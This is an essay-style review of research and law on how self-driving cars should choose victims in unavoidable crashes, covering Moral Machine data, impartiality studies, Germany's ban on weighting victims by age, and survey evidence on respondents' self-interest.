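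More than 99 percent of the users who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave Awad and colleagues data from 585,531 people. Answers still clearly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally, and equality was not the most common answer for any of these. Equality was the most common answer for sex, fitness, swerving, and the choice between pedestrians and passengers, where the Moral Machine had found only weak preferences. The result clearly reversed only for social status, where users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often chose equality on the slider.

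The website started each slider at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices the user had just made. A user who had spared the young in both age dilemmas would probably find the age slider set well towards the baby, and would contradict his own choices by moving it to the middle. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that a desire to appear consistent may have discouraged users from making such changes. They note that many users did move the age slider closer to the middle, which left the preference for children somewhat weaker but still strong.

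As a stricter test, Awad and colleagues looked only at users who had moved the slider in question. Between 190,862 and 581,496 people had moved each slider, and the pattern was the same. This test excludes people who left a slider alone out of laziness, but it can also exclude people who believe in equality. Someone who had spared the young once and the elderly once might have found the age slider already in the middle and left it there because he agreed with it.

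But the starting positions cannot explain the whole pattern. In the original experiment, the average marginal component effect (AMCE) was 0.35 both for sparing people who crossed legally and for sparing people of higher status. The two sliders should therefore have started about equally far from the middle on average. Yet users mostly kept the preference for legal crossing and gave up the preference for status. The slider data are good evidence that users rejected status as a criterion, because they had to move the slider away from the website's estimate to do so. The evidence on age is weaker, because the starting position favoured the result that Awad and colleagues found. They could have measured the starting position's influence by starting a random half of the users at the midpoint.

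### What "equally" means

Both sides treated equality as a single option, but respondents may have understood it in several ways. In Bigman and Gray's question about numbers, 99.6 percent of people wanted the car to save more lives rather than fewer when they had to choose between the two. With the equality option available, that share fell to 60.0 percent, and 39.7 percent chose to treat the larger and smaller groups equally. If they meant that the car should toss a coin, it would kill the larger group half the time. It seems more likely that many of them meant that every life counts the same, which most people would take as a reason to save the larger group. With the reworded option, only 17.9 percent chose equality.

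Bigman later worked on this problem with two of his commentators. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) starts from the philosopher Bernard Gert's view that impartiality only rules out certain influences on a decision. A car that ignores sex still needs a rule for what to do. It could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between killing a man and killing a woman. All of these rules are impartial, but who dies depends on which one the car follows. If a woman is in the car's path and a man is beside it, staying on course will certainly kill the woman, so the two do not have an equal chance of surviving.

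Sometimes one rule is not enough. Suppose a car is about to hit a mother and her child, and can save either one by swerving, but not both. Staying on course would kill both, so a better policy is to choose at random which way to swerve. This combines random choice with saving as many people as possible.

In November 2023, the researchers asked 102 people about three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. Each dilemma appeared three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the third answer. Participants chose the impartial answer 76 percent of the time when the rule was to stay on course, 67 percent when it was to choose at random and 61 percent when it was to alternate. The preference for staying on course fits earlier surveys described in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, in which people wanted a car to stay in its lane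 and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this led to the best outcome.

Random choice has considerable support too, even when it could mean an extra death. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, asked 389 Americans about a car that must kill either one pedestrian or two. Of these, 67.6 percent chose to kill the one, but 30.6 percent wanted a random draw. Another 372 people considered an algorithm that could send a specialist to only one of two patients: a 50-year-old with a 75 percent chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85 percent chance. A random draw was chosen by 51.1 percent, while 32.0 percent saved the older patient and 16.9 percent saved the younger. This suggests that being slightly younger counts for little when the older patient is more likely to survive, though a gap of nine years is much smaller than the one between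 a child and a pensioner.

At least some people seem to choose a random draw on principle, not only to avoid responsibility. To test this, Bodenschatz and colleagues had German students decide whether one person or two others would lose money they had earned in the laboratory, or leave it to a random draw. When the loss was real, 23 of 50 chose the draw, compared with 18 of 52 when it was hypothetical, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Another 72 students rated how moral each choice was, and half of them gave their highest rating to the person who had used the draw.

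### Sex, status and age

The table compares the results for the three traits. The two percentages are the shares of answers that favoured ignoring the trait.

| Trait | AMCE in the Moral Machine | Most common slider answer | Ignore the trait (Bigman and Gray, reworded option) | Follow an impartial rule (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.12 for women | Equality | 92.6% | 89.5% |
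| Status | 0.35 for higher status | Equality | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | 0.49 for the young | Save the young | 61.1% | 41.2% |

Around nine in ten people want the car to ignore sex however researchers phrase the question, which practically settles the dispute about this attribute. Users of the Moral Machine spared women slightly more often than men, but we would expect this if they used sex only to break ties.

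Status is a more interesting case because the preference in the Moral Machine was not small. Awad and colleagues concluded that users had an implicit bias against low-status victims and would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it, which is very close to Bigman and Gray's view. Some people may have moved the slider to the middle because equality is the respectable answer, a risk that Awad and colleagues acknowledge for explicit questions in general. Even so, their answers show which principle they are prepared to defend. The quarter of answers that favoured one side in the 2025 study may also reflect something other than a belief in unequal worth. The dilemma set a doctor against a homeless person, and a respondent could want to save the doctor for the sake of future patients.

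The equality option greatly reduces the apparent preference for saving the young but does not remove it. The share of people who openly chose to save the young was 22 percent in Bigman and Gray's main study, 39 percent with the reworded option and 59 percent in the 2025 study. The 2025 sample was small, but chance could move its result by only up to about ten points, which is not enough to explain the gap with the earlier studies. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman think the difference may come from asking people to choose a concrete rule instead of asking directly about equal treatment.

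The Moral Machine's figure also conflicts less with these results than it seems to. If the 38.8 percent who chose to spare the young when offered the reworded option always spared them, and nearly everyone else chose at random, the AMCE would be about 0.39, not far below the Moral Machine's 0.49.

People may disagree about age because those who favour the young can also claim to value everyone equally. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* distinguishes between equal treatment, which rules out treating people differently by age, and equal consideration, which allows it because a child has more years of well-being ahead. In its virtual driving experiment, where participants had to hit someone, about 90 percent saved a child over an adult or an elderly person, and 72 percent saved an adult over an elderly person. Some participants may have thought they were counting everyone's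 interests equally, but that the younger person had more at stake because they had longer to live. People who reason this way could read an option to treat people "equally" in either sense.

### One preference or several

Awad and colleagues left open whether the two methods were measuring the same thing. People might have a single, stable set of preferences that each method captures differently, or they might have "fragmented, inconsistent preferences" and each method brings out different ones.

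Much of the evidence is compatible with people having a stable set of principles. Someone might most want the car to ignore sex, next want it to save women, and least want it to save men. She would choose equal treatment when it was available and saving women when it was not, without changing her mind. She might also prefer a car that stays on course to one that saves the child, but prefer saving the child to tossing a coin. Her answer about age would then depend on whether the researchers offered staying on course or tossing a coin, even though her ranking of the rules stayed the same.

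A ranking like this cannot explain why people would reject a rule under one description and accept it under another. If "treat equally" and "decide without considering age" describe the same policy, a person with settled preferences should give the same answer to both. Because Bigman and Gray changed both the sample and the wording, their studies do not show how many people would answer differently depending on the wording. To find out, researchers could randomly assign the wordings within one sample.

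People may also use different standards for different questions. In *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, an online survey of 330 people, respondents rated random decisions as the most just and morally right, but slightly more of them said they preferred decisions based on ethical rules. If someone thinks a coin toss is the fairest way to choose between a child and a pensioner but still wants the car to save the child, it is not obvious which answer is her principle. One could show her both answers and ask which she would give up. The status slider came closest to this, because users saw an estimate based on their own choices and could correct it. They tended to give up the preference for high status, which is a reason to treat it as a bias they would reject. They mostly kept the preference for the young, but in that case the slider was initially set to favor the young.

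## Germany's ban on choosing victims by age

When researchers let people answer that a car should ignore age, a large minority still wanted it to save the young. German law bans cars that favor the young from the road. The ban goes back to a government commission that reasoned from the constitution and from moral principles instead of surveying the public. It finished in June 2017, more than a year before the Moral Machine's results appeared, so it could not have used them.

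### The Ethics Commission's rules

Germany's transport minister set up the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The other 13 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of an automobile club and a consumer federation. The full commission met five times, heard outside experts and tried out automated cars. A working group under Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law, dealt with unavoidable harm. The ministry published the commission's 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

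The commission's first demand was that manufacturers prevent dilemmas, for example by making cars drive defensively. Rules 7 to 9 deal with the accidents that remain.

Under rule 7, a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The commission knew that even this rule could have bad results. Hitting a road tanker could cause an oil spill, and other property damage could cut off a large city's electricity. The commission adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would prevent the most harm in most cases.

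Rule 8 concerns a choice between one human life and another. The commission thought that no one could standardise such a choice, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question, because it depends too much on the particular situation, including how the people involved behave. It noted that under German criminal law, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court looking back at the emergency may find him not to blame. Programmers cannot easily turn such a judgment into an instruction for future cases.

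The commission was also uneasy about who would decide. In its example, a car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead, and the only way to avoid them is to drive over the cliff. A human driver can choose to risk his own life. If a programmer has already made the choice, someone else has decided whether the driver dies, though most people may think the decision right.

Rule 8 explains why no program can settle these cases perfectly. But if a car's software contains no instruction for a dilemma, its ordinary braking and steering routines will still determine who is hit.

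Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, and physical or mental constitution). It also prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another, which means justifying some people's deaths by the saving of others. Yet under the same rule, "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". The rule also forbids people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing people who do not.

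The commission reconciles the ban on offsetting victims with the permission to reduce injuries by arguing that nobody knows who the victims will be when the programmer writes the rule. Suppose that a car must hit either one person or two, and that a road user is equally likely to be any of the three. Her chance of being hit is 1/2 if the car picks a group by coin toss, but 1/3 if it always hits the smaller group. Always hitting the smaller group is therefore in her interest beforehand, even if she later turns out to be the one who is hit. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance but lowers the risk for everyone.

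This argument works only if the rule reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure", as the commission required, and that condition is hard to meet. Someone who always cycles alone will never be in the larger group, so in these crashes the rule raises his chance of being hit from 1/2 to 1, while a family that travels together benefits every time.

Even where the condition holds, the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It left open the case where several people are already in immediate danger and the only issue is how many of them to rescue. Choosing the course that kills the fewest people seemed reasonable there, but the members could not reach a consensus. Foot's tram shows how hard it is to make this distinction. She expected people to steer towards the one workman. Whether the commission's position forbids this depends on whether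 the runaway tram already endangers him along with the five or he is safe until the driver turns.

### The hijacked aircraft

The commission took its position on offsetting from a case about terrorism. In January 2003, just over a year after the 11 September attacks, an armed man in a hijacked light aircraft circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed without a fight. Two years later, the Aviation Security Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft as a last resort if someone was going to use it to kill people. Six people challenged the provision, arguing that they flew often and that the state could now deliberately kill them if they were victims of such a crime.

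The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the provision void. One reason was that the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons in such an emergency. Another reason, which matters more for self-driving cars, was that the provision violated the right to life and human dignity. The court reasoned that the passengers and crew of a hijacked plane are defenceless, and that if the state shoots them down, it treats them as objects and kills them "as a means to save others". The state also has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but only by means the constitution permits.

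Defenders of the provision argued that the people on board were doomed anyway. If the protection of a life depended on how much of it was left, this would be about as strong a case as possible, because the people on board had minutes left and those who could be saved had decades. The court rejected the argument, ruling that each person's life and dignity have the same protection however long they will live. It would be hard to accept this and also believe that a 70-year-old's life deserves less protection than a 20-year-old's because it will probably end sooner.

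But the ruling does not settle what a car should do. The judges considered whether the state may deliberately kill innocent people who pose no threat themselves. A car that is certain to hit one of two pedestrians will kill somebody whatever its makers decide. The commission acknowledged this difference, and it also acknowledged that constitutional lawyers and ethicists dispute the court's position.

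The judges did allow one distinction between victims. They held that shooting down an aircraft carrying only attackers would not violate the attackers' dignity, because they had created the danger and could end it at any time by giving up. Many survey respondents seem to reason similarly when they let a car's decision depend on whether pedestrians are crossing illegally but not on their sex. But a pedestrian who ignores a red light is very different from an attacker, and the ruling does not support killing people for minor offences.

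### From a code to binding law

The commission's rules had no legal force of their own. On 23 August 2017 the government adopted a plan to implement them, according to *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. Lawyers debated what the constitution required. In *Tod durch Algorithmus?* ("Death by algorithm?"), von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) raised the concern that if a law let algorithms decide about life and death, people could take it as approval of the idea that some lives are worth more than others.

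In 2021, Parliament changed the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless cars in approved areas. These cars must have an accident-avoidance system that aims to avoid and reduce harm. If every option would harm something, the system must consider the importance of what each would harm and give human life the highest priority. If every option would endanger someone's life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

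The government explained the ban in its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), citing the Ethics Commission, human dignity and the right to life. It gave age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics. Because these are only examples, the ban presumably also covers occupation and nationality.

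The ban is narrower than rule 9 in that it does not mention offsetting victims against one another. The number of people in a car's path is not a personal characteristic of any of them, so a manufacturer could argue that a car designed to reduce harm may steer towards the smaller group, although the government's notes also required any rule for dilemmas to respect the constitution. The ban applies only when danger to someone's life is unavoidable, so it does not stop a car from slowing down near a school because children may run into the road.

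Parliament last amended the Road Traffic Act in May 2026, and the clause still has the same wording in the official online text, Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909).

A nearly identical ban applies across the European Union. The EU's 2022 technical rules for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, prohibit "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans" when a risk to life is unavoidable. A car also must not put the lives of its occupants above those of people outside it. The rules recommend that cars take account of how vulnerable road users are, which could conflict with the ban because a frail pensioner is more likely than a young adult to die from the same impact. There is no conflict if vulnerability depends on how someone is travelling, and elsewhere the rules give pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users. *Commission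 Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added requirements for cars that park themselves but did not change the ban.

A United Nations forum approved the first worldwide regulations for fully autonomous driving on 24 June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), and require manufacturers to test their systems rigorously, submit to safety audits and monitor cars in use. A car approved under international rules would still be subject to the German ban, because the Road Traffic Act requires both an approval and an accident-avoidance system that meets the three conditions.

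### Arguments for and against putting the young first

The commission listed age next to gender and gave no separate argument for including it. Yet Bigman and Gray's respondents were much less willing to have cars ignore age than gender. Philosophers and health economists have long debated whether age differs morally from other traits, mostly when discussing scarce medical treatment.

The simplest argument for saving the young is that it saves more years of life. A 20-year-old may have 60 years ahead and a 70-year-old 15. But this argument alone also implies that we should save one 20-year-old rather than five 75-year-olds with 10 years each, since 60 is more than 50. Many people who want to save the young would still want to save the five.

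The health economist Alan Williams made a different argument in *Intergenerational Equity* (1997), based on the idea of a "fair innings". People say that someone who dies in old age has had a fair innings, which in cricket is a turn at batting. On this view, everyone is entitled to a normal span of healthy life, traditionally 70 years. Someone who dies at 25 has been cheated of most of that span, while someone who reaches 85 has had more than the entitlement. Because the argument is about fairness over whole lives, the years a person has already had matter as well as the years they could still gain. Williams concluded that it justifies giving the old even lower priority than they would get under a policy of producing as much health as possible.

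In *Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) proposed a "complete lives system", which aims for as many people as possible to live through all the stages of a life. It favours younger people, people with a better prognosis and larger numbers of people, and uses lotteries between similar candidates. In public health emergencies it can also favour people who are needed to save others. Priority is highest between about 15 and 40, above that of babies, because adolescents and young adults have already received years of care and education that an early death would waste.

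The philosopher John Harris defended the opposing view in *The Value of Life* (1985). He argued that none of us knows how long we will live, and that whether we are 17 or 70, we stand to lose the rest of our lives. If two people both want to go on living, each loses everything by dying, so neither has the stronger claim. This view also has the awkward consequence that someone who will die of an illness next week, but wants to live until then, seems to have as strong a claim as someone with 50 years ahead. The Constitutional Court accepted something close to this when it protected passengers with only minutes to live, but only as a limit on what the state may do to them.

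If the choice is between a healthy 20-year-old and a healthy 70-year-old, the first three views all favour saving the 20-year-old. They no longer all favour the same person if a car must hit either a 30-year-old man whose illness will kill him in 10 years or a healthy 65-year-old woman who can expect to live another 20.

| View | What matters | Whom the car should save |
|---|---|---|
| Most life-years | He has 10 years left and she has 20 | The woman |
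| Fair innings | He has had 30 years and she has had 65 | The man |
| Complete lives | His age counts for him, his prognosis against him | No automatic answer |
| Equal wish to live | Both want to go on living | Neither, so a coin toss is fair |

A car could not apply most of these views even if the law allowed it. Its sensors might estimate a pedestrian's age, but they would not detect the man's illness.

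The Moral Machine cannot show which of these arguments its users had in mind, because its characters were simply young or elderly, with no medical histories. The baby in a stroller came first in the ranking of characters, which fits the life-years and fair-innings arguments better than the complete lives system. But it also fits a protective feeling towards small children that has little to do with any of these arguments.

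Persad and his colleagues also reject the charge that age-based priority is discrimination like favouring one sex. Most people remain the same sex all their lives, so a rule that favours women permanently disadvantages the same men. But everybody who is 65 was once 25, so if a rule favours the young throughout people's lives, each person benefits from it when young and is disadvantaged by it when old.

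With this reply, the commission's own reasoning about unknown victims can be used against its ban. Suppose each person has a two-in-a-million chance of being the younger person in one of these crashes and, decades later, the same chance of being the older one. If cars decide by coin toss, each person has a one-in-a-million chance of dying this way while young and the same chance while old. If cars always spare the younger person, the chance of dying young falls to zero and the chance of dying old rises to two in a million. The total risk is the same, but the death would come late in life, which most people choosing at birth would probably prefer.

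I think this is the best argument for age-based priority, and it explains why a person can treat age differently from sex without being inconsistent.

One objection is that a person who is 70 when the rule takes effect has her risk doubled without ever having had the earlier benefit, though that unfairness would fade as new generations grew up under the rule. A deeper objection is that the commission required a rule to reduce everyone's risk, but this one only moves risk from one part of life to another. The Constitutional Court's reasoning also suggests that people have a claim to equal protection at every moment of their lives. If they do, it is not enough that the same rule would have protected a pensioner when she was 25.

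### Whether public verdicts should guide the law

Since there are serious arguments on both sides, lawmakers might want to let the public decide. Several philosophers have argued that the Moral Machine is the wrong way to find out what the public should decide, or that the public's answers have no authority.

In *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster* (2019), Abby Everett Jaques objects that the experiment presents a choice of policy as if it were a choice about a single accident. A person looking at one picture may spare the fit pedestrian over the large one without much thought. If every car followed that choice as a rule, large people would face more danger than others each time they crossed a street. A society that adopted the rule would give them a lower standing, and this wrong does not appear when each picture is judged alone. Her objection also applies to age, but less strongly if the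 lifetime argument is right, because people do not stay in the disadvantaged group all their lives.

Johannes Himmelreich raises broader problems with trolley cases in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018). The car must have lost enough control to make a crash unavoidable but kept enough to choose its victim, and these assumptions conflict. Trolley cases also lead people to look for a moral answer when they need a political one, since people who reasonably disagree about ethics still have to share the roads. Himmelreich would rather study everyday situations, such as how a car should approach a crossing when it cannot see clearly. Slowing down makes pedestrians safer but delays traffic. Because thousands of cars with the same software will make this trade-off every day, it could affect far more lives than any rule for dilemmas.

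Himmelreich's political point applies to moral theories as well as surveys. If citizens disagree and none can simply impose an answer, their views must enter the decision somehow. The point rules out deriving the correct policy from a theory or a survey without a procedure that people on the losing side could accept.

Harris, who also defended the equal claims of old and young, is more hostile. In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), he argues that the experimenters discover what the public prefers, present this as public acceptance, treat that acceptance as a moral licence, and finally take the licence as permission to program cars to spare some people and condemn others. The step from acceptance to licence is invalid. If most people in a town agreed that cars should hit homeless people before executives, the homeless would have just as much reason to complain. But Awad and colleagues had denied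 that policymakers must follow the public's preferences, so the objection is stronger against proposals to automate voting than against the experiment.

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020), Geoff Keeling defends trolley cases against several objections, including the claims that such crashes will not happen and that real crashes differ morally because they involve risk. He answers that a case can help us work out which features of crashes matter morally even if it does not resemble a real crash. For example, if two imaginary accidents differ only in the victims' ages, our judgments about them can show whether we think age matters. Engineers would still need an account of how to act when the ages are uncertain.

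This argument supports Foot and Thomson's use of such cases, but it gives no special authority to a count of quick answers.

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane propose a way to combine such counts with ethical argument in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and Controversial Novel Technologies* (2021). Reflective equilibrium means adjusting principles and verdicts about cases until they fit together, much as Thomson did on her own. In the collective version, policymakers deliberate by comparing data on public attitudes with competing ethical theories. They can set aside a preference that no plausible theory supports. Public attitudes should carry more weight where theories reasonably disagree than where there is an ethical consensus.

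The proposal deals easily with Moral Machine users' preference for saving people of high status. Hardly any theory supports that preference as a general rule, and users mostly gave it up when they reached the sliders. Age is harder, because the fair-innings argument supports the public's preference for saving the young, Harris's argument opposes it, and both positions are reasonable. This looks like the kind of disagreement in which public attitudes should count for more. But those attitudes are also least clear here, because the share of people who openly favour the young changes so much with the wording and the alternatives offered.

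It also matters who deliberates. Survey volunteers are unrepresentative, but so was the Ethics Commission, which had 13 men among its 14 members and included two managers from car companies. Unlike the survey volunteers, the Commission published its reasons, which let critics find the gap in its argument about unknown victims, and an elected parliament then decided what to enact. Researchers could do something similar by showing survey respondents the lifetime argument and the objection about people who are already old, then asking them again. If most still favoured the young, lawmakers would have better evidence of a considered principle. German lawmakers would still have to show that acting on it was compatible with protecting every life equally.

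## Human drivers, self-driving cars and the respondent's own stake

Germany's ban applies to the systems that steer driverless cars, and most of the surveys described so far also asked what a car should do. Anyone who treats the answers as evidence of moral principles assumes that people would say much the same about a human driver. They also assume that respondents answered as neutral judges, although a respondent may own a car, walk to work or be 70 years old. Researchers have tested both assumptions and found that neither holds completely.

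### Sacrificing one person to save four

Malle and colleagues (2015) published the first comparison of people's moral judgments about humans and about robots. Scheutz and Malle explain that the group designed a new version of the trolley dilemma in which either a human or a robot decides. The agent could do nothing and let four people die, or sacrifice one person to save them. Across two online experiments, 316 participants judged whether the agent's choice was permissible, whether it was wrong and how much blame the agent deserved.

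Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice the one person, and blamed it more than the human for not doing so. They generally thought a human was permitted to make the sacrifice too, but blamed a human more for intervening than for doing nothing. Komatsu and colleagues (2021) later found part of this pattern in Japan, where participants judged a robot more harshly than a human for failing to act.

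These answers don't show that people value lives differently when a robot decides. A participant may think that four deaths are worse than one in both cases, but forgive a man who cannot bring himself to kill someone. She has no such reason to forgive the robot if she thinks it feels no reluctance. She would then apply the same principle about lives to both, but think it fair to demand more of the robot.

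People can also agree about what should happen and still assign blame differently. In *AI in the Sky*, more than 80 percent of participants thought the agent should launch a missile, and they held a human drone pilot and two artificial agents to the same standard. But the pattern of blame differed between humans and machines. *AI in the Sky* attributes this to people less readily seeing a machine as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command, that could justify its decision. Participants in the Moral Machine judged what a car should do, not whom to blame, so this kind of difference would not affect its results.

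The expectation that robots will save the greater number also has limits. People expect this when the alternative is to do nothing, so *Innocence over utilitarianism* tested a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option, in eight experiments with 3,752 participants in total. The agent could save either one innocent accident victim or two people who had caused the accident. Participants judged a robot more favourably when it saved the one innocent person, and a web survey of about 19,000 people gave the same result. Many of Bigman and Gray's respondents made a similar exception for people crossing legally.

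### Whether a machine should decide at all

A person can have a view about whom a car should spare and still object to the car making the choice. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), an earlier paper by Bigman and Gray, reports nine studies of this objection. In one, 242 people from the US and Canada read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Some then read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and others that an autonomous computer program would. Participants rated whether this was appropriate, whether the driver or program should decide, and whether it should be forbidden. On a scale from 1 to 5, average approval was 4.33 for the human and 2.80 for the program.

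Bigman and Gray found the same aversion to machines making parole, medical and military decisions. It persisted when participants learned that the machine's decision had turned out well, so it was not just a fear of mistakes. Participants were averse partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. Describing a machine as more capable of feeling did not make people more accepting, and giving it greater expertise did so only when the researchers made its advantage over humans very obvious.

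Participants were also more accepting if the machine only advised a human who made the final decision. But in four later studies by the psychologist Everett and colleagues, with 2,604 participants, people were more averse to moral advice from an AI system than from a human.

The Moral Machine gave users no way to object that a computer should not choose between a child and a pensioner. Someone who holds this view might prefer an impartial rule such as staying on course, since the car would then do the same thing whoever was in front of it. This could be one reason why staying on course was the most popular of the three impartial rules in the 2025 study by Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman. If so, part of the support for impartiality in surveys about cars comes from distrust of machines, and the same people might allow a human driver to favour the child.

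### A car that people want others to buy

Respondents also have their own interests. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who later worked on the Moral Machine, ran the six online surveys in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* between June and November 2015. They paid American participants 25 cents each to consider cars that could save pedestrians by sacrificing their passengers.

In the first survey, 76 percent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also rated the most moral way to program a car, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties), and the median answer was 85. But when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, 23 percent of participants in the second survey approved of it.

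The third survey asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car, in some cases with a family member. Even then, they rated the morality of sacrificing the passengers above the midpoint of the scale. But when asked how likely they were to buy a car that would do this, on a scale from 1 to 100, those imagining a family member beside them gave a median rating of only 19. The median was 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if this killed 10 or 20 pedestrians.

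Another 267 people divided 100 points among several kinds of program. They did this separately for how moral each program was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars having it, and how likely they were to buy a car with it. A program that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for a car the participant would buy.

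The researchers call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by choosing selfishly, but everyone does worse if they all do. To see why cars can create one, suppose that in a rare type of crash, a car must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, and that everyone rides and walks equally often. If each person's yearly chance of being the passenger is one in a million, their chance of being one of the pedestrians is ten in a million. The table gives a buyer's yearly risk of dying in such a crash, in deaths per million.

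| | Everyone else's car minimises deaths | Everyone else's car protects its passenger |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's car minimises deaths | 1 | 11 |
| The buyer's car protects its passenger | 0 | 10 |

Whatever other people buy, she lowers her own risk by one in a million if she chooses the protective car. But if everyone reasons this way, each person faces a risk of ten in a million, compared with one in a million if everyone had bought the car that minimises deaths.

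Governments often solve such problems by requiring everyone to cooperate, but participants did not want this either. Their average agreement with legally enforcing the sacrifice was below 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 in every scenario. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. The researchers therefore warned that if self-driving cars prevent many ordinary accidents, a law that delays their adoption could cause more deaths than it prevents in the rare dilemmas. They also cautioned that they had measured opinion at the very beginning of a public debate, and that it might change.

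In the fifth survey, 376 participants considered sacrifices by human drivers and by algorithms, and gave both a median of 70 for morality. They were somewhat more willing to enforce the sacrifice by law when an algorithm made it, but on average they opposed enforcement for both. This makes sense if they thought a passenger's sacrifice was admirable but not something others could demand. Asking which car is "more moral" cannot separate what is admirable from what is required. A person who holds this view can refuse to buy the self-sacrificing car without betraying her principle, so her refusal does not necessarily show that she is selfish or does not really believe in saving the greater number.

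Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, put a similar dilemma to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and to two versions of it that they had trained on solutions to economic games. They trained one version to maximise its own payoff and the other to give weight to what would be right if everyone did it. Both versions endorsed saving more lives, but the self-interested one became less willing to buy the car when family members were at risk. The original GPT-4o consistently favoured other people over itself. None of the three models has a family or rides in cars, so their answers show which preferences a model can imitate, whereas human buyers were thinking about their own deaths.

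### Passenger, pedestrian or observer

In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) had 184 people watch the moments before a crash in virtual reality, as a passenger, a pedestrian or an uninvolved observer. Some saw a human driver and others a self-driving car. After watching two possible outcomes, they chose the more acceptable one and rated their confidence.

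When a car carrying two people had to hit two pedestrians or veer towards a cliff, respondents' preferences depended on whether they answered as passengers, pedestrians or observers. Compared with passengers, observers had about five times the odds of preferring the cliff, and pedestrians about three and a half times. When a parked van replaced the cliff, nearly everyone preferred to endanger the people in the car, presumably because they expected those people to survive.

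The participant's position made no clear difference when a group that included children faced a larger group of adults. Participants generally preferred to endanger the adults, with an estimated probability of 0.71, although this put more people at risk. They did so whether a human or a computer was driving, which is some evidence that the preference for saving children is not specific to machines. But the study divided its participants among eight conditions, with about 23 people in each, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Nobody saw the crash as a child, because the researchers wanted to avoid that artificial situation. They instead added an adult to each group and showed the scene from that adult's viewpoint.

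The confidence ratings suggest that observers are not especially good judges. Among participants who chose to protect the children, observers were less confident than those who stood in either group of pedestrians. Observers have no stake in the result, but they may also find it harder to take the question seriously.

In a second study, 368 people watched simple animations online. In some of them, a car could hit between one and four pedestrians or swerve into a freight train, endangering its only occupant. When a human was driving, people who saw the scene as a pedestrian tended to favour swerving even to save one person, whereas observers favoured it only when four pedestrians were in danger. When the car drove itself, people in all three positions largely agreed, and support for swerving rose once there were two pedestrians. People may therefore answer more impartially when asked about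 a machine than when asked about a person. The evidence is thin, because it depends on a complicated interaction between the type of driver, the respondent's position and the number of lives, and there was no significant overall difference between human drivers and self-driving cars.

*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) found a stronger effect of position, even for self-driving cars. In four experiments, participants tended to protect themselves even when there were clearly more people on the other side, though they became more willing to save the larger group as more lives were at stake. A fifth experiment found no sign that a wish to look good had distorted the answers.

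Users of the Moral Machine saw each crash from outside, and the website did not tell them to imagine being one of the characters, so their answers were probably less self-protective than a passenger's would have been. But they knew their own age, and an elderly user could easily see that a rule favouring the young would disadvantage her.

### Choosing from behind a veil

In 1971, the philosopher John Rawls proposed a way to remove such interests. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what their wealth, health, race or sex will be. They may care only about themselves, but since they could turn out to be anyone, they have to consider how a principle affects everyone. Rawls expected them to choose principles that make the worst position as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar idea but expected people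 to choose whatever gives the best result overall.

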